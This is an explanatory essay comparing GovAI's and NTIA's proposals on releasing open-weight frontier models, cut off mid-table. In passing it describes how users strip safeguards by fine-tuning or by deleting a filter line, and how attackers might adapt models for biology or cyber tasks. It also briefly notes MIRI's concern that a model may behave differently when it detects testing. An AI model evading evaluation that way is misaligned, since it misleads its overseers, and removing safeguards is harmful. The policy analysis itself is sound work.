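# GovAI's and NTIA's Proposals on Open-Weight Frontier Models

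## Open weights and the positions on releasing them

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Since 2023, developers, researchers and governments have argued about whether to release the most capable models this way. Two reports take positions between stopping all such releases and allowing all of them. In September 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. In it, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that developers should withhold some future models at first and share them by more controlled routes. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA advised the President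 to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for the time being.

### What a downloaded copy allows

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long calculation, and the weights are the numbers in that calculation. A training algorithm sets them by running the model on a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the output. Training is the expensive part, and Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a frontier model in 2023 at $10–100 million. Someone who has the finished weights needs little else besides the architecture (the code that lays out the model's structure) and inference code, which loads the weights and runs the model. Programmers can easily write inference code themselves or have a chatbot write it, and it need not match the developer's own. A company that publishes its training code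 but not its weights gives away much less, because few outsiders can afford to repeat the training.

In 2023, a model's weights usually took up less than 256 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The largest models are now much bigger. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) ranks Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as one of the two most powerful open-weight models of summer 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Anyone can still store that, but running the model takes data-centre hardware.

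NTIA lists three consequences of releasing weights, one of which is that users can customise the model in ways its developer never planned. They mostly do this by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data at a small fraction of the original cost. For example, someone might fine-tune a model on a language that its training data lacked. Seger and colleagues judge that a graduate-level course in machine learning is enough preparation for this. Other methods need no new data, such as quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on smaller machines.

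Users can remove safeguards from open-weight models. Developers often fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can fine-tune it again to undo this and share the altered copy. Some safeguards are in the inference code, which runs the model, rather than in the weights. The image generator Stable Diffusion had a content filter there that users could remove by deleting one line. Giving a model a new dangerous skill is harder because it requires a suitable dataset, computing power and some expertise.

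The developer also can no longer see or control what users do with the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and inspect the data that customers submit for fine-tuning. This control is incomplete, because users get around it with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks"), but NTIA found that the countermeasures available to a hosted service do not work reliably on downloaded models.

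Finally, people can run the model on their own machines without sending data to its developer. This may be the only reason hospitals and banks want open weights, but it also means that nobody is in a position to notice misuse.

### Why a release is permanent

Seger and colleagues say that there is no "undo" function for releasing a model's weights. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, can delete a file, but everyone who already has it can share it some other way. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a repaired version, but users may never install it, and people who want to exploit the flaw have good reason not to.

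Developers can withdraw a closed model after releasing it. According to Stanford HAI, a 2026 Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fully offline. No comparable order could recall Kimi K3, because its weights are already public. A developer that delays releasing weights can still publish them later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are out, which is why both documents emphasize what happens before a release. NTIA concludes that restrictions work best on models that have not yet been released.

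### The steps between closed and open

Developers have more than two options. Irene Solaiman, an AI policy researcher, arranged them along a gradient from fully closed to fully open, which Seger and colleagues reproduce. The main steps look like this:

| Form of access | What outsiders get | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing. DeepMind kept its Chinchilla model this way | Nothing to end |
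| Hosted use | A website or app, such as ChatGPT | Yes |
| API | A connection between their own software and the model, which the developer can filter and monitor | Yes |
| Research API (a special kind of API) | Remote access that lets approved researchers fine-tune or inspect the model | Yes |
| Gated download | The weights, for named and vetted recipients only | Only if nobody leaks them |
| Open download | The weights, for everyone, often without the training data | No |
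| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation, as with GPT-J | No |

Staged release means moving a model along these steps over time, with pauses to see what goes wrong. Structured access means giving different people different permissions. GovAI's alternatives to open release draw on both.

The biggest change in the table comes at gated download, where the weights are first stored on other people's computers. Meta released its first LLaMA large language model this way in early 2023, approving researchers case by case. Within about a week someone leaked the weights, and they have been publicly available ever since.

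### Why "open-source" is a disputed word

Seger and colleagues call a model "open-source" if the public can download its architecture and weights free of charge. Many people object to this usage because open-source software has had a settled definition since 1998. Its ten criteria for the licence include free access to the source code and no discrimination against any group or field of use. Meta described Llama 2 as open-source, although its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade using the model's output to train other language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, called Meta's description false and misleading.

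The initiative has since written *The Open Source AI Definition*, under which weights qualify only if they come with the code that produced them and information about the training data. According to slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), an open-source industry group, Llama and Mixtral do not comply, while OLMo and BLOOM are among the examples that do. The security writer Bruce Schneier considers the definition too lax because it lets developers keep some training data secret. He argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that in a neural network "the training data is the source code".

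The term matters because "open-source" carries a reputation that volunteers earned over decades with software that anyone could read and check. In a piece published by the AI Now Institute (2026), Meredith Whittaker calls the transfer of that reputation to AI models "narrative arbitrage". James Landay, who directs the Stanford institute, welcomes downloadable weights but has a similar complaint. He described their release to Stanford HAI as "open distribution", pointing out that people who download the weights still cannot see what the model was trained on or why it behaves as it does.

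The licence matters less for questions of risk. Seger and colleagues set it aside, arguing that developers can hardly enforce terms on a file they no longer control, and that someone planning serious harm will not worry about breaching them. "Open-weight" is the safer term because it means only that the weights are available, though the analyst firm RedMonk would reserve it for models under a true open-source licence and call the rest "weights available".

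### The case for release and the case against

Supporters of release argue that wide access spreads both the benefits of AI and the power over it. The explainer on open models by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called the benefits of open platforms for "progress, safety, economic development, and cultural diversity" overwhelming. It also quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who suspected that some large companies were lobbying for licensing requirements because they "would prefer not to have to compete with open source". The investor Marc Andreessen went furthest. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* reported that he wanted open-source AI to spread without any barriers. Microsoft published a more guarded case for release in the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations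 had signed by early August. The signatories concede "real and distinct risks", including the difficulty of tracing or reversing modified versions. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure, and they ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions".

Opponents object to releasing weights because users can remove a model's safeguards and developers cannot recall the weights. In autumn 2023 protesters outside Meta's San Francisco office accused the company of "irreversible proliferation", according to an IEEE Spectrum report that beSpacific reposted. David Evan Harris, whom CSET quotes on this side, accepted that no single entity should be the gatekeeper to AI but said unsecured models pose "an enormous risk that we are not yet able to contain". The bluntest recent statement is a heading in *AI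 #179 Part 2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz: "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He allows that someone might knowingly accept the danger, and that people can disagree about how capable a model must be before it is dangerous. Above that level of capability, he thinks, a society full of such models either loses control of them or has to monitor everyone who might be running one, so withholding the weights would leave people freer.

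Very few people defend a complete ban. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander looked for the leaders of the anti-release side and found that nobody had "admitted to it" and that most AI safety organisations were "quietly neutral". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, did not sign the letter, but wrote days later that his company had never advocated a ban. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He disagrees with the signatories about whether broad access favours defenders. He fears that in biology it favours attackers, because someone with a capable model might make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. He proposes to settle this factual dispute by testing models before release.

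GovAI's report does not fit easily into the two-camp picture. CSET placed a sentence from it under the heading "In Opposition to Opening Models", but in that sentence GovAI referred only to "some highly capable foundation models" that developers were likely to build soon, and acknowledged that open-sourcing had greatly benefited most software. CSET calls the clash of two camps an oversimplification later in the same explainer.

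In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, brought experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to Bellagio, Italy. The resulting paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), had appeared by the summer with eighteen signatories, including Seger and Solaiman. It set out seven points of emerging consensus, beginning with the view that open and closed models both have legitimate roles and will continue to coexist. The signatories agreed that a small subset of models, mostly future ones, might call for "precautionary friction" such as staged release. They also found no compelling evidence that any major AI company had so far released an open model that it clearly should not have, but they called this judgement tentative because methods for assessing the overall effect of a release were so immature.

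The eighteen signatories were invited by a think tank and are not a representative sample of the field. They do not include LeCun, Ng or Andreessen. The points were not binding, and the group added seventeen questions it could not answer. Still, it is telling that the signatories included the lead author on GovAI's report, since the text treats open release as a "positive and enduring feature" of AI. The signatories could still disagree about whether particular models should be released openly, and GovAI and NTIA were both working on that problem.

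### Where the two documents come from

GovAI's report is a research paper with no official standing, so the developers, standard-setting bodies and governments to which it addressed recommendations did not have to respond. Its 22 authors worked at places including Cambridge, Harvard, the Brookings Institution and the Canadian AI institute Mila. They state on the first page that being an author does not mean endorsing every claim.

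The paper concerns "highly capable foundation models", meaning general models that perform a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. It avoids the more usual term "frontier models" because the frontier moves, and a model that could help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a newer one overtakes it. According to the paper, the models of 2023 had arguably not yet crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks, so the proposal was aimed at the next generation.

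President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 instructed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA, to consult the public on models with widely available weights and to report to the President within 270 days. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report in July. The report is advisory and did not require developers to change anything. NTIA concluded that the evidence could not settle whether restrictions were warranted at that time, or whether they would "never be appropriate in the future".

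The order also limited the subject to "dual-use foundation models". These have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control through deception. The definition covers models even if they have safeguards, but it excludes smaller models. NTIA named this exclusion as a limitation of its own work, because many highly capable open-weight models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and better training methods kept letting small models match what larger ones had done before. GovAI's definition is based on performance and has no minimum size.

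## GovAI's case for withholding some models and sharing them in other ways

Seger and colleagues argue that some models developers are likely to build soon may be able to cause extreme harm. They add that publishing the weights of such a model may help attackers more than defenders, and that developers can achieve much of what people want from openness in other ways, at less risk. When all of this is true of a model, they argue, its developer should withhold the weights, at least initially. They leave room for a later release because safeguards may improve and society may get better at coping with what the model can do.

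### How dangerous a model would have to be

Seger and colleagues use "extreme risks" to mean significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. Their examples include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and models that help non-experts obtain biological weapons. A footnote mentions earlier work that put the scale at, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but they set no threshold of their own. Without one, two developers could follow the advice in good faith and reach opposite decisions about similar models. When Daniel Filan interviewed Seger for the AI X-risk Research Podcast in autumn 2023, she anticipated the demand to define "significant" and answered it with examples. She also said that researchers still had to work out when a capability is too dangerous to release.

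In the main text, Seger and colleagues call it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could pose extreme risks. In a footnote, they say they do not claim that existing models are too risky and make no prediction about the next generation. These statements are in some tension, but they are compatible if the assumption is a rule for planning, in the way that people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. They did have some evidence for it, since Anthropic had reported, after tests by biosecurity experts, that the effect of language models on biological misuse was probably small but could become serious within two to three years. Whether the precaution is worthwhile still depends a lot on how good the alternatives to open release are.

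Filan asked whether a model too dangerous to publish is also too dangerous to build. Seger replied that a coordinated halt to AI development was unlikely and that it is easier to keep people safe if the most dangerous models do not spread widely. Her answer assumes that the developer can be trusted with the model and can stop others from stealing it.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

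Supporters of open release often point to software, where publishing the code lets many people find and fix faults. Seger and colleagues agree that openness in software usually favours defenders. To see whether the same is true of AI, they use five factors from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who studied how publishing research affects the balance between attack and defence.

| Factor | Bug in ordinary software | Flaw in a released model |
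|---|---|---|
| Would people have the knowledge anyway? | Attackers would probably find the bug themselves, so publication gives them little | The weights give attackers knowledge and opportunities they would otherwise lack |
| Can they put it to use? | Yes, with programming skill | Running the model is cheap, and more and more people know how to modify it |
| Who helps to find a solution? | Many outside programmers | Mostly research teams with scarce talent and computing power |
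| Do good solutions exist? | A patch is fairly easy to write and usually removes the bug | Fixes are often partial |
| How hard is it to spread the solution? | Automatic updates make it easy | Users have to install a new version, and some prefer the old one |

In the interview, Seger emphasized most how hard it is to fix models. Programmers can usually find the faulty lines in ordinary software, but nobody understands the inside of a large model well enough to do the same. Users may not adopt even a good fix, because safety updates often remove abilities. Someone who uses an image generator to make nude art, for example, has a reason to keep the old version.

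The comparison somewhat overstates how reliably software gets fixed, since Seger and colleagues say elsewhere in the report that users of open-source software fail to install patches more often than not. Filan also offered a counterexample from AI. Some of his colleagues had found ways to beat KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go, with few resources by making moves it handles badly. KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness, and his colleagues checked whether the fixes worked. The attack required only the ability to play against the program, so keeping the weights private would not have ruled it out. Seger accepted this as a real benefit of openness but expected it to shrink as models become larger and their problems harder to define.

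A more serious difficulty is that the software comparison is about repairing the model, whereas the extreme risks come mainly from people using a model that works as intended. If someone designs a pathogen with AI, the relevant defence is a vaccine or better disease surveillance, and defenders could use the same open model to develop these. When Filan raised this, Seger said she was wary of an arms race and would rather prevent misuse, but admitted that she was not answering the question very well. The five factors do not settle whether openness favours attackers or defenders either. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded only tentatively that it will favour attackers as models become more capable, and Seger and colleagues also call this conclusion tentative, since the balance varies with the model, its use and the parts released. The conclusion is strong enough to justify checking models before release,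 but it does not show that any particular model should stay closed.

### What openness offers, and what could replace it

Seger and colleagues examine three benefits of open release, beginning with outside evaluation. They concede that a large and varied group of outsiders will notice problems that a developer misses. Some abilities emerge only months after release, and others only after someone modifies the model, so evaluators need to be able to experiment with it. Instead of open release, they suggest independent auditors, "red teams" who try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and rewards for members of the public who report problems. OpenAI offered $20,000 in credits for reports of problems with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but these revealed little that its own testers had not already found.

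The main loss from withholding a model's weights is independent scrutiny, because a developer that decides who may examine its model can choose friendly auditors, or researchers whose work suits its commercial interests. In response, Seger and colleagues propose that governments consider mandatory audits, with the results going to the public or a government overseer. This would help, but the alternative to open release would then work properly only if governments act, while anyone can examine an open-weight model without permission.

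The second benefit of openness, faster progress, varies with the kind of progress. Openness helps most with finding new uses for a model, because people can adapt it and test it thoroughly in their own products. Seger and colleagues would replace some of this with plugins, which connect a model to other services and could be reviewed by the developer first. That would preserve a good deal of experimentation, but people would need permission for it. They think openness does less for frontier research, where outsiders lack the computing power, data and staff, and they doubt that speeding up such research is always desirable. Safety research falls in between. Seger told Filan that other methods could secure "the vast majority" of the safety benefit, partly because work on the largest models already needs well-resourced institutions, though this was her impression rather than a measurement.

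The third benefit is distributed control. Stability AI's Emad Mostaque defended releasing Stable Diffusion by arguing that no "centralized, unelected entity" should control such a powerful technology. Seger and colleagues reply that open weights greatly help more people develop AI, but do much less to give the public a say in how companies and governments use it. Releasing a model can even strengthen its original developer, which can absorb outsiders' improvements and hire people who already know its tools. Seger and colleagues propose giving the public more direct influence through citizens' assemblies, elected oversight boards and regulation.

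These proposals, such as a citizens' assembly, would give people a voice in a company's decisions, but not the independence from the company that a downloaded model offers. A country without a leading AI company may value that independence highly. Seger has since become Director of Digital Policy at Demos, a British think tank, according to GovAI's profile of her. In July 2025 Demos published *The Open Dividend*, a strategy for the UK. As described in Mozilla's *Open by Design* (2025), it argues that wider access to models, data, computing power and safety tools would lower costs and strengthen the country's control over its own technology. Mozilla supported that work and campaigns for openness, so its account is not neutral.

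### Staged release

In GovAI's version of staged release, a developer first offers a smaller version of its model through an API. The developer watches how people use the model, studies the effects and adds safeguards where necessary. If satisfied, it offers a larger version and repeats the process. A developer that has to add many safeguards learns that it should not publish the weights, because users would remove them. Seger told Filan that if months pass without serious problems, the developer can go ahead with open release.

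The best-known example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. The company published a version with 124 million parameters in February, versions with 355 million and 774 million in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. It also gave research partners access to study the model's biases and ways of detecting text it had written. But the public could download the weights at every stage, so each step was irreversible. GovAI proposes keeping the early stages behind an API, where the developer can still change course.

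Seger and colleagues say that larger models can develop abilities that smaller ones lack, so under staged release a developer can learn only a limited amount about the next model from a smaller one that caused no problems. API users also cannot modify the model as freely as people who have the weights. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that pausing between stages makes people wait longer for useful models, and that the developer can lose customers to competitors that skip the process. They suggest regulation that would make the whole industry follow the same steps, which would remove the competitive disadvantage, but people would still have to wait.

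Some companies that publish weights still support the idea. Thinking Machines Lab, the American developer of the open-weight Inkling models, recommends staged releases in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) and says it will repeatedly choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It considers both whether a model is safe and whether the world around it is ready, which is close to GovAI's view that a model may become safe to open later.

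### Gated downloads and research access

Some research requires the weights themselves, or something close to them. Seger and colleagues suggest gated downloads for such research, despite the leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023. They expect such leaks to be frequent, because the files are easy to share without a trace. They want the developer to check each applicant's past work, funding and intended use, as banks have to check their customers, and to put a distinct fingerprint in each copy. The fingerprint might identify the leaker and so discourage leaks, but the developer could not recover a leaked model. Giving the weights only to researchers who need them lowers the chance of a leak, but even one leak would be too many for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people.

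A research API avoids this problem because the weights stay with the developer. Researchers who measure a model's answers may need only ordinary API access, but those who study how it produces them have to inspect and change its internal values. Ordinary APIs can also leave researchers without basic facts about a model. One group that wanted to study a particular training technique had to drop a comparison between two families of OpenAI models because it could not tell whether the technique was the only difference between them.

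The developer also decides which tools researchers get through a research API, so it can influence what they study even if it never interferes with their conclusions. Seger and colleagues call this "independence by permissions" and propose that an outside body with members from several sectors decide who gets access and how much. Demos returned to the subject in *Open horizons*, which followed an expert workshop in June 2024. According to OpenMined's post on the report, it recommends broader access for researchers and describes how secure computing environments could let outsiders study closed models without exposing the developer's intellectual property. OpenMined makes software for this purpose and took part in the workshop.

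### The five recommendations

Seger and colleagues end with five recommendations:

1. Everyone who builds or regulates AI should accept that certain models will be too dangerous to open at first.
2. Developers should assess the risks rigorously before deciding, including how other people might modify the model.
3. Developers should consider alternatives, such as staged release and access for researchers and auditors.
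4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should work out together when it is safe to release each part of a model, such as weights, code or training data.
5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

The last of these goes well beyond voluntary restraint. Governments could make developers liable for harm they could have foreseen or prevented with reasonable care. Liability is flexible and fairly cheap, but it is hard to prove who caused the harm when a criminal has modified the model, and courts act only after the damage is done. Governments could instead require licences or risk assessments before release, with fines for breaking the rules. Seger and colleagues point out that only regulation can enforce compliance before a developer publishes the weights, and see liability as a supplement. They decline to recommend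 a particular combination.

Seger and colleagues also accept that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a commercial advantage. A licensing system would probably suit companies that sell access to closed models better than those that give their weights away. A self-interested company can still be right about a danger, so the sensible response is to ask for evidence that outsiders can check. Seger and colleagues want open-source communities to help write the rules, partly to stop large companies from shaping them.

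### Testing what an attacker could make

The advice to consider modified versions before release has had an unusually direct trial at OpenAI, which published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the company altered copies of the larger model to make them as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. The team assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then compared their copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

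In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. In cybersecurity it scored below o3, and no model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered versions stayed below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

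These results support the decision to release, with some reservations. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 was not the most worrying model available for comparison. The team altered only its own model, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its open rivals than it was. But they listed several ways a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they had. They also warned that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a big step.

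OpenAI designed the main tests, set the threshold and made the decision itself. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, by the European think tank CFG, criticises the lack of external oversight and says that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reported that its authors knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported such tests before release.

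Experts have endorsed the tests more readily than companies have run them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls them a necessary step before open release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats them as required, but adds that researchers still do not know how to rigorously estimate a modified model's worst behaviour.

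If a model fails, Seger and colleagues suggest that keeping the dangerous ability out of the model is often better than adding a safeguard that users can remove. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss and found no substantial effect on its biology scores. The Singapore document cites a more encouraging experiment, in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than safeguards added after training did.

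Because testing is uncertain, the burden of proof matters. GovAI proposes that a developer default to other forms of access if it finds significant threats that outweigh the benefits of openness. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a developer may open a model only with credible evidence that it can effectively mitigate the risks. A test that finds no serious danger could satisfy GovAI's rule, but it would not satisfy the stricter one if a more skilled attacker might find something the testers missed.

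## What commenters told NTIA and why it did not recommend restrictions

Commenters also disagreed about the burden of proof. NTIA published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in February 2024. Anyone could reply within 30 days, and nobody had to answer every question. The questions ranged from broad ones, such as how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models, to narrow ones, such as whether weights become "widely available" once 10,000 organisations have them. NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments, although the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362.

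### Counting the comments

The policy writer Dean Ball, who had submitted a comment himself, tried to gauge the overall opinion in the 332 comments. In Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, he describes giving all of them, more than half a million words, to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in a single prompt, and to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in large portions. Both estimated that roughly 80% of the comments broadly favoured open models. Ball had no time to check this by hand, but his own impression was nearer 70%. He thought ambiguous comments might explain the difference.

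The figure also depends on what "in favour" means. The commenters Ball counted as in favour included many who thought the most capable models should be closed at first and opened after a delay. GovAI had proposed something similar for some models, so someone who agreed with GovAI could easily be counted in the 80%.

Even an accurate count would not measure public or expert opinion. The commenters were self-selected, technology companies were overrepresented among the businesses that replied, and a trade association's comment counts the same as a private citizen's. Some commenters also appear more than once, since seven academics signed both of the joint submissions discussed below, and one think tank signed a joint letter while its research centre sent a separate comment.

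Ball concludes that openness should be the default and that those who want restrictions should have to justify them. The number of comments cannot establish that. His better argument is that enforcing a ban would require a staggering degree of government control over how people use computers. His analysis is more useful for showing who wanted what. Almost all the organisations that asked for bans or severe restrictions were AI safety nonprofits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for them.

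### Who should have to prove what

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, proposed one of the strictest rules. Its *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) argued that developers should release weights only if they can be confident that this will not cause significant harm. MIRI thought the models of early 2024 probably could not cause a catastrophe, and it favored making them more open because outside research is valuable. But its rule would become very hard to satisfy as models improved, because MIRI believed that no test could establish the limits of what a model can do. Users keep discovering new ways to prompt and fine-tune models, and a model may behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it. For more powerful models, MIRI wanted the government to fund controlled access for researchers.

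Twenty-one researchers from Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere started from the same lack of knowledge but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In a comment published by Stanford HAI (2024), they argued that the government should impose substantial requirements on developers only if it has substantial evidence that open models add risk. They thought such evidence existed for two harms: nonconsensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. Even for these, they suspected that the best place to intervene was downstream of the weights.

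Neither group could show what future models would do, so their disagreement was about which mistake would be worse. Governments may be too late to recall the weights if they wait for evidence. They can lift restrictions they imposed too early, but by then researchers and businesses will have lost work they could have done. This difference supports MIRI's rule where the possible harm is catastrophic, but the rule is too strict for lesser harms because few useful technologies could meet it.

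OpenAI (2024) proposed that developers assess the catastrophic risks of any highly capable model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, whether or not they plan to publish the weights. It would exempt cheaper models, because an assessment could use up much of a small developer's budget. For open-weight models, it said the tests should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model. OpenAI later tested gpt-oss this way. A cost threshold is practical but would soon become outdated. MIRI estimated that the computing power needed to train an equally capable model halves about every eight months, which would reduce it to an eighth in two years.

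OpenAI also expected today's most advanced capabilities to spread eventually, whatever any one developer decides. Withholding a model would delay that spread, which is useful only if people prepare in the meantime. OpenAI suggested screening orders for synthetic DNA, improving the detection of new disease outbreaks, and giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to models so they can strengthen their defences.

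OpenAI also reported that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models themselves. NTIA noted that the hackers were using closed models even though open ones were available.

Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, drafted a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The 23 organisations and 24 academics who signed it accepted that openness sometimes makes risks worse. They wanted clear evidence of how open models compare with closed ones, and they preferred enforcing specific laws, such as those on civil rights and unfair trade, over broadly restricting weights. That approach suits discrimination or fraud better than bioterrorism, because punishment after an attack would come too late to prevent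 the harm.

### Encryption, chips and China

Daniel Castro, who directs a think tank called the Center for Data Innovation, opposed any restrictions on open models. In *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, Castro (2024) compared such restrictions to the export controls that the United States once placed on strong encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann published PGP, a program that let anyone encrypt messages. The government investigated him for breaking the controls but eventually dropped the case. Castro said officials came to see that the controls kept encryption out of American products without keeping it from criminals. He expected restrictions on AI to fail similarly, because China and other countries would supply the open models that American developers could not.

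Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank, worried about the same rivalry but reached a different view. Withers (2024) pointed out in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that the United States limits chip exports to make it harder for China to train advanced models. A Chinese laboratory can get around those limits by downloading a finished American model. A hostile state could also fine-tune the model on secret collections of hacking techniques. Withers suggested encouraging the release of models level with or slightly ahead of China's, while discouraging the release of the most advanced American ones.

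The comparison with encryption has a weakness: one programmer could write PGP, but only a few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so governments have far fewer sources to control. Withers acknowledges that his plan works only while the United States is ahead, and Chinese developers have since released some of the world's strongest open-weight models.

### Whether openness can come with safeguards

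Many commenters supported open models with "appropriate safeguards". Ball thought they wanted incompatible things. He quoted an answer from Claude 3 Opus that the benefits of open models are inseparable from the lack of central control, so reducing the risks means taking more control.

This argument is right about safeguards inside a published model, since users can remove them. It is less convincing about precautions that developers take before publication. Under staged release, the public waits longer while the developer keeps control, but the delay is temporary and the developer learns something from it. Ball comes close to accepting this. He says open models were then 12 to 18 months behind closed ones and calls the situation "a reasonable balance between openness and safety".

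Staged release does not entirely remove the conflict between openness and control. If a model proves dangerous while it is still behind an API, the developer must still choose between them. Measures outside the model, such as screening DNA orders, avoid this problem because they keep working after release. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group (2024) therefore had good reason to ask NTIA to compare risks across the whole range of release methods, not just fully open and fully closed release.

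### The marginal-risk test

NTIA assessed open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what closed models and other technology already make possible. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. Open weights make the risk greater than it would be if similar models stayed closed.
2. The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models that are too small to count as dual-use foundation models.
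3. The risk comes from future releases and goes beyond what people can already do with published weights.

NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. It included the third condition because restrictions work best on weights not yet published. It also warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

The approach goes back to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which appeared about a week after NTIA's request. In a post about the paper, Kapoor and colleagues describe a 2023 MIT study as a cautionary tale. The MIT researchers examined what an open model could tell someone about making a pandemic pathogen and recommended against letting weights spread, but they did not check how much of the information was already on the internet. RAND and OpenAI did compare people who had a language model with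 people who had only the internet, and neither found that the first group did significantly better.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing a risk:

1. Identify the threat and the likely attackers.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
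6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier analyses and found only one complete, a study of child sexual abuse material. GovAI's report was among the other six because its discussion of cyberattacks gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any attacks and did not compare open models with closed models or the internet. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis may still be correct. GovAI's report was also mainly about models that did not exist yet, so nobody could have collected such evidence about them.

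Phishing can be used to test NTIA's conditions. Suppose a scammer wants to send thousands of employees an email that mentions their job and their manager. An open model would help him more than a closed one because nobody could monitor his requests or close his account. The difference may be small, since a request for a polite email about an invoice looks innocent and a closed model might well write it too.

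An open model makes personalised phishing messages much cheaper to produce than older technology did. But scammers already wrote such messages by hand, and email filters and malware warnings can work whether a person or a model wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues found that a 2023 study of AI phishing had not examined whether open models help scammers get past these defences. If anyone can already download a model that writes convincing emails, a new one adds little unless it can do something more, such as research the victims by itself. NTIA thought that phishing and similar deception might be the most significant near-term cyber risk from open weights, but restricting the next model would probably do little to prevent it.

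The third condition could miss the gradual build-up that OpenAI's team warned of after testing gpt-oss, because officials would compare each new model only with those already available. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

Restrictions on dual-use foundation models would also not have affected the best-documented harms. People were already using open models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. NTIA noted that these models had far fewer than 10 billion parameters, which is too few to count as dual-use foundation models.

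### Three options and a finding

NTIA considered three policies:

| Policy | For | Against |
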